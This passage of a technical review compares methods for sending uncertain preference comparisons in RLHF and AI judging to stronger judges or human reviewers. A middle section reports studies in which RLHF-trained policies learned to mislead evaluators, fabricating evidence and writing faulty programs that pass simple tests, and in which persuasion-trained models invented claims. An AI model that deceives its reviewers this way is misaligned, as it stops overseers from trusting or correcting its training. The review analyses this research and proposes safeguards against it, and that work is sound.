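|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 1.22 | not asked | 0.6 |
| A over C | −0.9 | 1.34 | A is better | 2 |
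| A over D | 1.2 | 1.21 | not asked | 1.2 |
| B over C | −1.5 | 1.33 | tie | 0 |
| B over D | 0.6 | 1.20 | not asked | 0.6 |
| C over D | 2.1 | 1.28 | not asked | 2.1 |

A response's leave-one-out advantage is its average lead over the other three, so called because the baseline leaves out the response itself. For A it is (0.6 + 2 + 1.2) / 3 = 1.27, compared with 0.30 without the judge. With the judge, C's advantage drops from 1.50 to 0.03, B's rises from −0.50 to 0, and D's stays at −1.30.

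The optimiser multiplies each response's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, the direction that makes the response more likely. This step therefore makes A more likely and D less likely, and hardly changes the probability of B or C. Without the judge, it would have favoured C most.

No single set of scores can produce all six leads any more. A leads C by 2 and C ties with B, so A should lead B by 2, but it leads by only 0.6. Averaging still works, and the four advantages still add up to zero because each pair raises one response's advantage by as much as it lowers the other's. C also keeps its credit for beating D, since that pair's uncertainty was just below the threshold.

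### Accuracy against random routing

Before training a policy, Xu and colleagues tested the router on two benchmarks with known answers. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, and RM-Bench has 11,943, with responses written so that judging by style often leads to the wrong choice. As a control, they sent the judge the same number of comparisons, chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share routed | Accuracy, routed by uncertainty | Accuracy, routed at random |
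|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty router sent 24.1% of RewardBench comparisons to the judge and achieved about two-thirds of the improvement available from sending all of them. Random routing achieved 18% of that improvement. On RM-Bench, with 44.1% of comparisons routed, the uncertainty router achieved 69% of the available improvement and random routing achieved 45%. The uncertainty signal was therefore useful for choosing what to review, even though it was only weakly correlated with accuracy.

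In one category, RewardBench's chat questions, combining the reward model and the judge worked better than using either alone. The reward model scored 95.8% and the judge 95.5%, but routing 42.5% of all comparisons to the judge raised the chat score to 98.3%. The two must have made different mistakes, and u separated the reward model's mistakes from the judge's fairly well.

The largest gains came in mathematics and programming. On RM-Bench, routing 44.1% of comparisons raised accuracy from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in programming, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in chat. DeepSeek-R1 alone was right on 95.7% of the mathematics comparisons. A human reviewer with a few minutes per pair might do much worse, so routing to people cannot be assumed to produce the same gains.

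The uncertain comparisons also took the judge longer. Routing 24.1% of RewardBench took 540 seconds when the comparisons were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Routing by uncertainty was still a better use of the time, since random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1% and sent 42.5% of comparisons to the judge.

### Small gains in the trained policy

For the training runs, the policy also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It made one pass through 19,456 prompts in 76 batches, producing about 117,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues scored each trained policy on three benchmarks of open-ended questions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's response to that of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval results here are corrected for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

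| Training run | Comparisons routed | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| No routing | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| At random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| At random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
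| At random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty scored higher than random routing in eight of the nine matched comparisons. But the differences are small, and the comparisons are not independent, because the same six policies appear on every benchmark. The best Arena-Hard result is 1.7 points above training without a router, and each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points.

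Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They ran the AlpacaEval evaluation three times, but this measures noise in scoring a finished policy, not variation between training runs. The random runs suggest that this variation may matter. On Arena-Hard, two of the three random runs scored below the run with no routing, even though a more accurate judge had decided some of their comparisons.

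Another possible cause is the way verdicts are converted into leads. When the judge agrees with the reward model, a lead of 0.3 rises to 2 and a lead of 3 falls to 2. Random routing therefore changes the size of many leads that already pointed the right way. A control that kept the reward model's lead whenever the judge agreed would separate the value of better verdicts from the effect of this rescaling.

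AI models also graded all three benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for Arena-Hard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy whose responses deceived stronger AI judges, including GPT-4.1.

The router flagged far fewer comparisons in training than on the benchmarks. At a threshold of 1.30, it sent 42.5% of RewardBench and 44.1% of RM-Bench to the judge, but only 9.0% of the training comparisons. Xu and colleagues raised the training share to 18.3% by lowering the threshold to 1.20. By this measure, the policy's own responses appeared more familiar than the benchmark responses. At the 1.30 threshold, a team that used either benchmark to estimate its reviewers' workload would have overestimated it more than fourfold. The low share may help explain the modest gains, since the judge changed less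 of the training signal.

No run sent every comparison to the judge, so the largest possible gain is unknown. At the service's limit of 200 requests a minute, such a run would have needed nearly 10 hours of judging, while the run that routed 18.3% of comparisons needed under 2. Xu and colleagues note that faster judges have since become available. There is less reason to ration AI judges as they become cheaper, but human reviewers will remain scarce.

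### Score margins and confidence intervals

A simpler router would send cases to review when the top two scores are close. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this idea in best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes several responses and a judge picks one. For each of 500 prompts, an AI judge scored four responses from 0 to 100. The router then sent 25% of the prompts to a perfect reviewer, which always picked the response with the highest reference score.

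| How the router chose prompts | Average quality of the selected response | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest score margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest confidence interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest actual gain | 0.836 | 100% |

The judge gave a 95% confidence interval with each score. Only 74% of the intervals contained the reference score, so they were too narrow. They were still useful because the router needed only to rank the prompts by uncertainty. Scoring each response five times and measuring the spread worked about as well as asking for intervals.

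The margin failed mainly because the judge used only about 20 different scores. In 99% of cases the top two scores were equal, which left the router almost nothing to sort by. Landesberg also found a deeper problem in a larger set of 5,000 prompts, where the gain from review depends on two quantities:

expected gain = chance that the judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

Prompts with larger margins had slightly fewer errors, but those errors tended to be more serious. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so choosing prompts with small margins was little better than choosing at random. Prompts with wider confidence intervals, by contrast, had both more errors and more serious ones. The fifth of prompts with the widest intervals had 3.6 times the expected gain of the fifth with the narrowest.

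The margin's failure with coarse scores does not prove that a small lead would be a poor trigger in training. Landesberg tested a fixed judge on finished responses and trained no policy. In best-of-n selection, only the top choice matters and a mistake spoils one answer, whereas in training all six pairs affect the update and a mistake changes the policy that generates every later response. The pairwise model of Xu and colleagues would also avoid the problem with ties, because it produces a continuous lead.

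The formula for expected gain does apply to training, however. In the worked example, the verdict on A and C changed the lead by 2.9, and the verdict on B and C changed it by 1.5. If the judge had time for only one pair, A and C would have been more valuable, even though the two pairs have almost the same u. A router could multiply the estimated chance of error by the likely change in the advantages. Neither Landesberg nor Xu and colleagues tested this in a training run.

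### Waiting for human verdicts

Xu and colleagues suggest that their router could also send the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators. Delay was a minor problem with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Even the busiest run sent only about 280 requests per batch, many of them in parallel, and a system could raise the uncertainty threshold whenever requests exceeded the judge's capacity. If 20 people each took two minutes per comparison, a batch of 280 would take 28 minutes, and the run's 76 batches would add about a day and a half.

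The simplest option is to wait. Every verdict then applies to the current policy and the update works as before, but expensive hardware sits idle. The policy could write the next batch in the meantime, but it would then learn from responses that a slightly older version wrote.

Another choice is to drop the comparisons that need review. How the calculation treats the missing pairs then matters a good deal. In the worked example:

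| Response | Reward model only | With the judge's verdicts | Disputed pairs left out | Disputed pairs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.03 | 2.10 | 0.70 |
| D | −1.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 | −1.30 |

Leaving the disputed pairs out of the average gives C, the doubtful program, an even larger advantage than it had from the reward model alone, because its only remaining comparison is with D, the weakest response. Setting the disputed pairs to zero is safer, but C still finishes slightly ahead of A.

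Dropping the whole prompt would prevent this error but waste a lot of data. With 18.3% of pairs uncertain, about 70% of prompts would contain at least one uncertain pair if uncertainty were spread independently. Uncertain pairs probably cluster in some prompts, so the real share would be lower. The dropped prompts would also be the ones where the reward model most needs help, and the policy would train less on them.

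The remaining choice is to train on a provisional reward and correct it later. C would first receive its advantage of 1.50, then a correction of −1.47 when the verdicts arrived. The policy might have changed considerably by then, so the correction would have to be reweighted by the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For long responses, that ratio can become very large or almost zero, which could make late corrections noisy.

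Verdicts can instead correct the reward model, as in the Atari and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues. This does not undo earlier updates, but in Xu and colleagues' system it would make the router less likely to send similar comparisons to reviewers again, because each new comparison adds to Σ⁻¹ and so lowers u for others like it. In the simple case above, about 50 reviewed comparisons would reduce u from 1.40 to 1.20. Xu and colleagues describe retraining on the reviewed pairs as a natural extension but did not try it.

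A run with human reviewers could reasonably set disputed pairs to zero at first and retrain the reward model as verdicts arrive. The reviewers' delay still has to be short compared with the run. If they took a day and the 76 updates took less, their verdicts could help only the next run.

Human verdicts may also need a smaller weight. If a reviewer is right with probability q, the matching lead is ln(q / (1 − q)). This is about 2, the value Xu and colleagues used, when q is 88%, but only 0.85 when q is 70%. With a lead of 0.85 in the worked example, A's advantage would be 0.88 and C's 0.42, so a mistaken verdict would do less harm. The reviewer's record on deferred comparisons should determine q.

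### Policies that learn to persuade reviewers

Once reviewers' verdicts feed into the reward, the policy can earn more reward by persuading reviewers as well as by writing better responses. An early study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The evaluators then judged responses from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. They had no part in the training loop.

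Correctness barely improved, but people approved more of the responses, with approval rising by 14.3 percentage points for programs. The share of wrong responses they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs, and from 41.0% to 65.1% for story questions with a reward model trained for the task. After training, the policies fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

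This evidence is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

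Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models used on the story questions. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming result is less affected because the code truncated only about a third of the problems.

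The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that people with little time cannot check a long source either. The critique shows that the study is poor evidence about well-built RLHF, but the reply describes a real danger for deferral, because a reviewer with three minutes to check a long story may be in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story.

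More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models explicitly to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the models acted as prosecutors in historical criminal cases, and another AI model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a juror who was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Skeptical reviewers may therefore not be enough protection if the policy is rewarded only for changing their minds.

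The juror in that experiment determined almost all of the reward, whereas the judge in the experiment by Xu and colleagues decided at most 18.3% of comparisons. Occasional review should put less pressure on the policy to persuade, although retraining the reward model on mistaken verdicts would spread those mistakes to other comparisons. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem most effectively by combining guidance on acceptable methods of persuasion with a penalty for unacceptable ones. That penalty works only if someone notices the fabrication, so reviewers need the source material and enough time to use it. A team could also give a random sample of reviewed comparisons to a second reviewer with much more time. If the second reviewer overturned a growing share of verdicts during training, the policy might be learning to mislead the first reviewer.

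## RLTHF: human labels for comparisons an AI probably mislabelled

People can also review comparisons before the policy starts training. The run then never waits for reviewers, and the policy can't learn what persuades them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Microsoft, called reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. An AI labels every pair in a preference dataset. Between rounds of reward model training, people correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

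RLTHF needs only one reward model to choose which pairs humans should review. It selects pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the labels it was trained on, whereas Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among several reward models.

### The ranked curve

First, a general-purpose language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) picks the better answer in every pair, and a reward model trains on those choices. The reward model then scores both answers in each of its own training pairs:

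lead = score of the answer the AI chose − score of the answer the AI rejected

A reward model can contradict its training data because it sees each label only twice and mostly learns patterns that many labels share. A label that conflicts with those patterns gets a small or negative lead. If the model had memorised every label, all the leads would be positive and the ranking would be useless.

The leads, sorted from largest to smallest, form a curve that drops steeply, flattens out and drops steeply again. The elbow is where the first drop ends. The reward model strongly agrees with the AI's labels for pairs to the left of the elbow. Those labels are mostly right, so the method keeps them.

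The knee is where the second drop begins, and the labels to its right are the least accurate. The method reverses the labels with the most negative leads without human review. The cut-off is the reflection point, where the lead is the elbow's lead with the sign changed, so if the elbow is at 2, the reflection point is at −2. People review labels from the reflection point back towards the knee until the round's budget runs out.

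Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues expect the labels between the elbow and the knee to be right only slightly more than half the time. They consider it inefficient to review labels in this range, since each review beyond the knee should correct more errors. But leaving out the whole range would remove many kinds of pair from the reward model's training data. The back-off ratio sets how much of the range to leave out, starting from the knee. It begins at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds, as the labels improve.

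The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the next training set, normally four. Without this repetition, the far more numerous AI labels could outweigh the human corrections.

After retraining, the new reward model scores every pair again, including those left out, and the cycle repeats. The method runs on a random quarter of the dataset to concentrate the reviews. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset.

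### One round with ten pairs

Suppose an AI has compared ten pairs of summaries and picked the better summary in seven. Human reviewers have time to check two pairs, and the back-off ratio is 50%.

| Pair | Lead | AI's label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | right | keep |
| 2 | 3.5 | right | keep |
| 3 (elbow) | 2.0 | right | keep |
| 4 | 1.7 | right | keep |
| 5 | 1.4 | right | keep |
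| 6 | 1.1 | right | leave out |
| 7 (knee) | 0.8 | wrong | leave out |
| 8 | −0.4 | right | review |
| 9 | −1.3 | wrong | review |
| 10 | −2.6 | wrong | reverse without review |

The reflection point is at −2.0, so only pair 10 lies beyond it. A reviewer corrects pair 9 and confirms pair 8. If the next training set also includes the reversed label, it has 14 examples, all now correctly labelled: five AI labels, one reversed label and four copies of each of the two human labels.

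Correcting one label can expose similar mistakes in other pairs. Suppose the responses the AI chose in pairs 7 and 9 both contained an invented detail. The four copies of pair 9's corrected label train the next reward model to score invented details lower. The lead on pair 7 might then fall from 0.8 to −0.9, which would put it in line for review.

### Accuracy by round

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons of an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4o as the first labeller, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after the method had used 6% of the human labels (about 9,700). On TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% (about 6,500). These labels all came from a quarter of each dataset, so the method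 used human labels for about a quarter of the pairs it worked on.

A separate test used a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, and turned off parts of the method. Each round added human labels for 1% of the full dataset. In the columns marked "review only", the human labels replaced the AI's, with no repetition or back-off.

| Round | HH-RLHF, review only | HH-RLHF, full method | TL;DR, review only | TL;DR, full method |
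|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 79.9% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 82.7% | 75.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 | 75.3% | 84.7% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 87.7% | 76.0% | 83.7% |

Targeted review alone achieved almost nothing. Running the cycle without human labels did no better, reaching 75.7% and 75.2% after five rounds. The gains came from combining human labels with the rules for using them.

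This complicates the paper's comparison with random review, which added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. On HH-RLHF, the targeted method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per label, which implies that random review gained less than one point. But targeted review without repetition or back-off also gained only 0.8 points in the table above. The random baseline, as the paper describes it, only mixed human labels with AI labels. A fairer control would also repeat the random labels four times and drop doubtful AI labels. Without that control, the experiment shows that the full method works, but not how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs.

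Collecting the labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 points. Very small batches brought no clear benefit, so Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend about two large batches. That would suit human reviewers, who could work through thousands of pairs between training runs.

### Did it beat full human labelling?

The "human" labels in these tests came from the public datasets, with no new human review. Before the tests, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that disagreed with its scores, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Every label in the resulting "ground truth" therefore agrees with that reward model's scores.

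RLTHF made this change because both datasets contain many annotation mistakes, which collect in the same part of the curve as the pairs that are hard for the AI. Without the change, the method would have requested labels where they were least reliable and spread the mistakes through later rounds. But the test then used a perfectly consistent reviewer in place of a person who may be unsure about hard pairs. A team with real reviewers would still face unreliable labels on those pairs, and repeating each label four times would make the problem worse.

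The 6–7% figure also excludes some of the human work behind the experiment. The reward model that corrected the labels was trained on the full set of human comparisons, so even a small sample of corrected labels benefited from all of them.

For the downstream test, a 3-billion-parameter policy was trained on each version of the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the policy directly from labelled pairs, without using a reward model to score new answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained policy's answers with those of the policy before DPO, on 4,000 test prompts. The win rates were as follows:

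| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF's win rates are 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than those for the corrected human labels. With 4,000 prompts, chance differences of about 2 points between two independent win rates are not unusual, and the paper reports one figure per method, with no repeated training runs. RLTHF's lead over the original human labels is larger, at 7.1 and 2.9 points, but correcting those labels with a reward model closed much of the gap on HH-RLHF. A team that already had a full set of human labels could do the same.

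The result is good evidence that a cleaned-up dataset can match a fully labelled one, at least when an AI is the judge. The stronger claim that it beats full human labelling with 6–7% of the effort would need a test with fresh human labels. DPO also avoids the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, which is that the reward model has to judge new answers from a changing policy. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using their reward model for reinforcement learning but did not test it.

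### Mistakes that look like preferences

RLTHF assumes that the AI's labels are mostly right. A theorem by Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, gives a sense of how much this matters. They compare a policy trained only on correct labels with one trained on the same labels plus a number of AI labels. If a policy's shortfall is its distance from the best possible performance, then

shortfall without AI labels / shortfall with them ≥ √(1 + (AI labels / correct labels) × (1 − 2ε)²)

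where ε is the AI's error rate. By this formula, an AI label is worth a quarter of a correct one at an error rate of 25%, a twenty-fifth at 40% and nothing at 50%. For a dataset with 6% correct labels and 94% AI labels at an error rate of 25%, the ratio is at least 2.2.

The theorem treats the AI's errors as random noise, which tends to average out, unlike consistent errors. Suppose GPT-4o consistently labels confident answers as better, even when they are wrong. A reward model trained on those labels will score confident answers higher and give the mistaken labels large positive leads. Those labels then fall to the left of the elbow, where nobody reviews them. If GPT-4o occasionally chooses a hesitant but correct answer, that label may get a very negative lead, and the method would then reverse the correct label without review.

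RLTHF checks some of the pairs left of the elbow, but less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. Checking that many would expose an AI that had badly misunderstood the task, but a bias that made 3% of the labels wrong would produce only about five disagreements, which would be easy to dismiss as ordinary differences of opinion.

CoAct looks for such errors more deliberately. A language model answers each question several times, and the method labels the most common answer as better than the least common one. Part of the labelling budget goes to the questions whose answers vary most. The rest goes to questions that the model answers consistently but that are far, in its internal representation, from those where earlier checks confirmed its choice. A team using RLTHF could likewise reserve some reviews for pairs left of the elbow.

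### When uncertainty beats random choice

CoAct also compared several ways of choosing which pairs receive correct labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one base model started at 23.5% accuracy. After four rounds of labelling and training, random choice raised this to 34.6%, three uncertainty-based rules to between 36.6% and 39.4%, and CoAct to 43.6%. CoAct's figure also reflects its use of AI labels and newly generated questions. After one round on the harder MATH problems, however, random choice was slightly ahead of the three uncertainty-based rules (11.4% against 11.0–11.3%) and well ahead of CoAct (8.5%).

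In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that using a rule to select comparisons for labelling had no consistent advantage over random choice in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new answers and learning from labels on them. Their rule chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the rule as with random choice.

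The rule's clearest benefit was preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness, random choice lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, while the rule kept the change below half a point. Results from random choice varied widely between runs because only some of them collapsed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

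The type of task may explain why the two studies disagree. A correct label can settle a mathematics problem, but not a difference of opinion over which answer is more helpful. Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, that modern models already know so much that a random sample of their own answers is informative enough. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

Researchers also disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which ranks finished language models rather than training them, reports that choosing comparisons by uncertainty did consistently worse than sampling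 them uniformly.

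## Trust or Escalate: setting a threshold with guaranteed human agreement

A team can also use confidence scores to decide which automated verdicts need no review. Choosing the threshold is difficult because stated confidence can be far from actual accuracy. The team can solve this with a modest set of human-labelled cases, by looking for the lowest threshold at which the error rate on verdicts accepted without review stays under a chosen limit. The main tests of this idea come from image recognition and from evaluating finished responses, with no policy being trained.

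### From a confidence score to a promise about errors

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm for setting such a threshold. The user chooses a limit on selective risk and a small probability, δ, that the limit is exceeded. The algorithm ranks labelled cases by the classifier's confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and computes an upper bound on the error rate above it. If the bound is under the limit, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

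On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, one network was wrong on 6.5% of all images. With the threshold, it kept 79% of the images, with a guaranteed error rate under 1%. On the harder ImageNet photographs, another network kept 59% with a guaranteed error rate under 2%, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among its first five guesses. δ was 0.1% in both cases.

As with a fixed review budget, the confidence score only has to rank cases, but a poor ranking leaves few cases that are safe to keep. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

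### The threshold search in numbers

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied the idea to AI judges that compare two responses. A verdict counts as right if it matches the preference of most human annotators, or of the only annotator where the dataset has just one. The promise is that

P(judge agrees with people, given that it keeps the comparison) ≥ 1 − α

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. They set δ at 10% and usually had 500 calibration comparisons with human labels. The search runs as follows.

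1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for every calibration comparison.
2. At the highest threshold, count the comparisons the judge would keep, n, and its disagreements with the human labels, k.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the largest rate R at which k or fewer disagreements in n comparisons would still occur with probability δ or more:

   upper bound = largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

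4. If the bound is no higher than α, move to the next lower threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the target is 80% agreement, so α is 20%, and a team decides in advance to try five thresholds. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Kept, of 500 | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 12.9% | pass |
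| 0.90 | 130 | 15 | 11.5% | 16.0% | pass |
| 0.80 | 230 | 34 | 14.8% | 18.2% | pass |
| 0.75 | 300 | 50 | 16.7% | 19.8% | pass |
| 0.70 | 360 | 66 | 18.3% | 21.2% | fail |

The judge will keep verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.75, for a coverage of 60%. At 0.70 the observed disagreement rate is also under 20%, but 360 comparisons are too few to rule out a true rate above 20%. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed rate alone, GPT-4 met its target in only about half of 1,000 random splits of the data. The first threshold must also keep at least 11 comparisons, because with fewer, even perfect agreement would leave the upper bound on disagreement above 20%.

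Testing many thresholds normally raises the risk that one passes by luck, but stopping at the first failure avoids this. The first threshold in the sequence whose true disagreement rate is above 20% has at most a 10% chance of passing, and the search cannot reach a later threshold unless that one passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search does not test thresholds in order, so it has to divide δ among its steps (nine for 500 cases), which makes every bound stricter.

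### Cheap judges first

If the first judge's confidence is too low, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system abstained. Each judge has its own threshold, set using the calibration comparisons that earlier judges escalated, and each gets a third of δ. In the worked example, using δ/3 would raise the bound at a threshold of 0.75 from 19.8% to 21.1%, so the first judge would need a threshold of 0.80 and would escalate 270 of the 500 comparisons.

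The confidence estimate is called Simulated Annotators. The judge evaluates the same pair of responses five times, each time with a prompt that includes five examples of one annotator's past choices. Its confidence is the average probability it assigns to the preferred response. If the five prompts give response A probabilities of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40%, the average is 74%, so a system with a 75% threshold would escalate the pair.

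For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 21.7 points to 9.5. But the gap fell to 11.3 even when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. Real labels mattered more for ranking verdicts by confidence on TL;DR, the Reddit summaries. The chance that a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one was 76% with real labels, compared with 73% for both random labels and the ordinary method.

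| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Verdicts from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 28%, 28%, 44% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 24%, 59%, 18% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a test set for judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 49%, 22%, 29% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time on ChatArena and 63.2% on Auto-J. Jung and colleagues report costs only for ChatArena. At the 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per comparison, because each judge answered five times. With a single simulated annotator, the cost fell to 66% of GPT-4's, and coverage fell only slightly, to 60.9%. At an 80% target, the single-annotator version covered 77.6% of comparisons at 22% of GPT-4's cost.

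No reviewer took over the comparisons on which the system abstained, but a separate study of 600 ChatArena comparisons suggests how divided reviewers would have been. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the majority's average share of the votes was 90.2% on kept comparisons and 81.5% on abstained ones. With so few voters, random votes would give about 69% to 75%, so people were divided on many of the abstained comparisons. Abstaining on these is sensible in an evaluation, but sending them to a single reviewer would help less than if people agreed. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports a similar result for 60 cases in which two strong AI judges disagreed about whether a model had given in to a user. The human majority sided with one judge 29 times and with the other 27 times.

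### Confidence in newer judges

Later judges are more accurate than GPT-4 but are still often confident when wrong. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on pairs with one objectively correct response. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but not always with newer models. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 reported at least 90% confidence in 25% to 41% of its errors on preference comparisons.

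How a team obtains the judge's confidence also matters. On 490 pairs, Landesberg found an average error of 0.12 when the judge stated a probability and 0.27 when the probability came from the model's output tokens. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges comparing two search results often gave contradictory verdicts when the order was swapped. In about 75% of those cases, their confidence was above 95% both times.

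*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this weakness as a signal. It shows the judge the two responses in both orders and averages the probabilities, so confident verdicts that contradict each other end up near 50%. On one benchmark, with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the resulting confidence score ranked a right verdict above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for Simulated Annotators. The method also needs only two calls to the judge instead of five.

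SCOPE also has a looser rule for the threshold:

disagreements + 1 ≤ α × comparisons kept

In the worked example, 66 + 1 is less than 0.2 × 360, so the judge could use the 0.70 threshold and keep 72% of comparisons. This guarantee is weaker because it keeps the error rate under the limit only on average over many possible calibration sets. A team has only one set, and the threshold chosen from it may give an error rate above the limit.

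Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the original method with two cascades of newer open models and a target of 85% agreement. The cascades met the target in 90% and 74% of runs on ChatArena, but in only 47% and 37% on HH-RLHF. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not always rise with agreement, and a better-trained score raised the HH-RLHF figures to 52% and 43%. This explanation is incomplete, because poor ranking should make the threshold search stop early, which reduces coverage without violating the guarantee. Random splits keep the calibration and test cases alike, so a mismatch between them should not explain the failures either. Until someone finds the cause, a team should check the agreement rate on labels that were not used to set the threshold.

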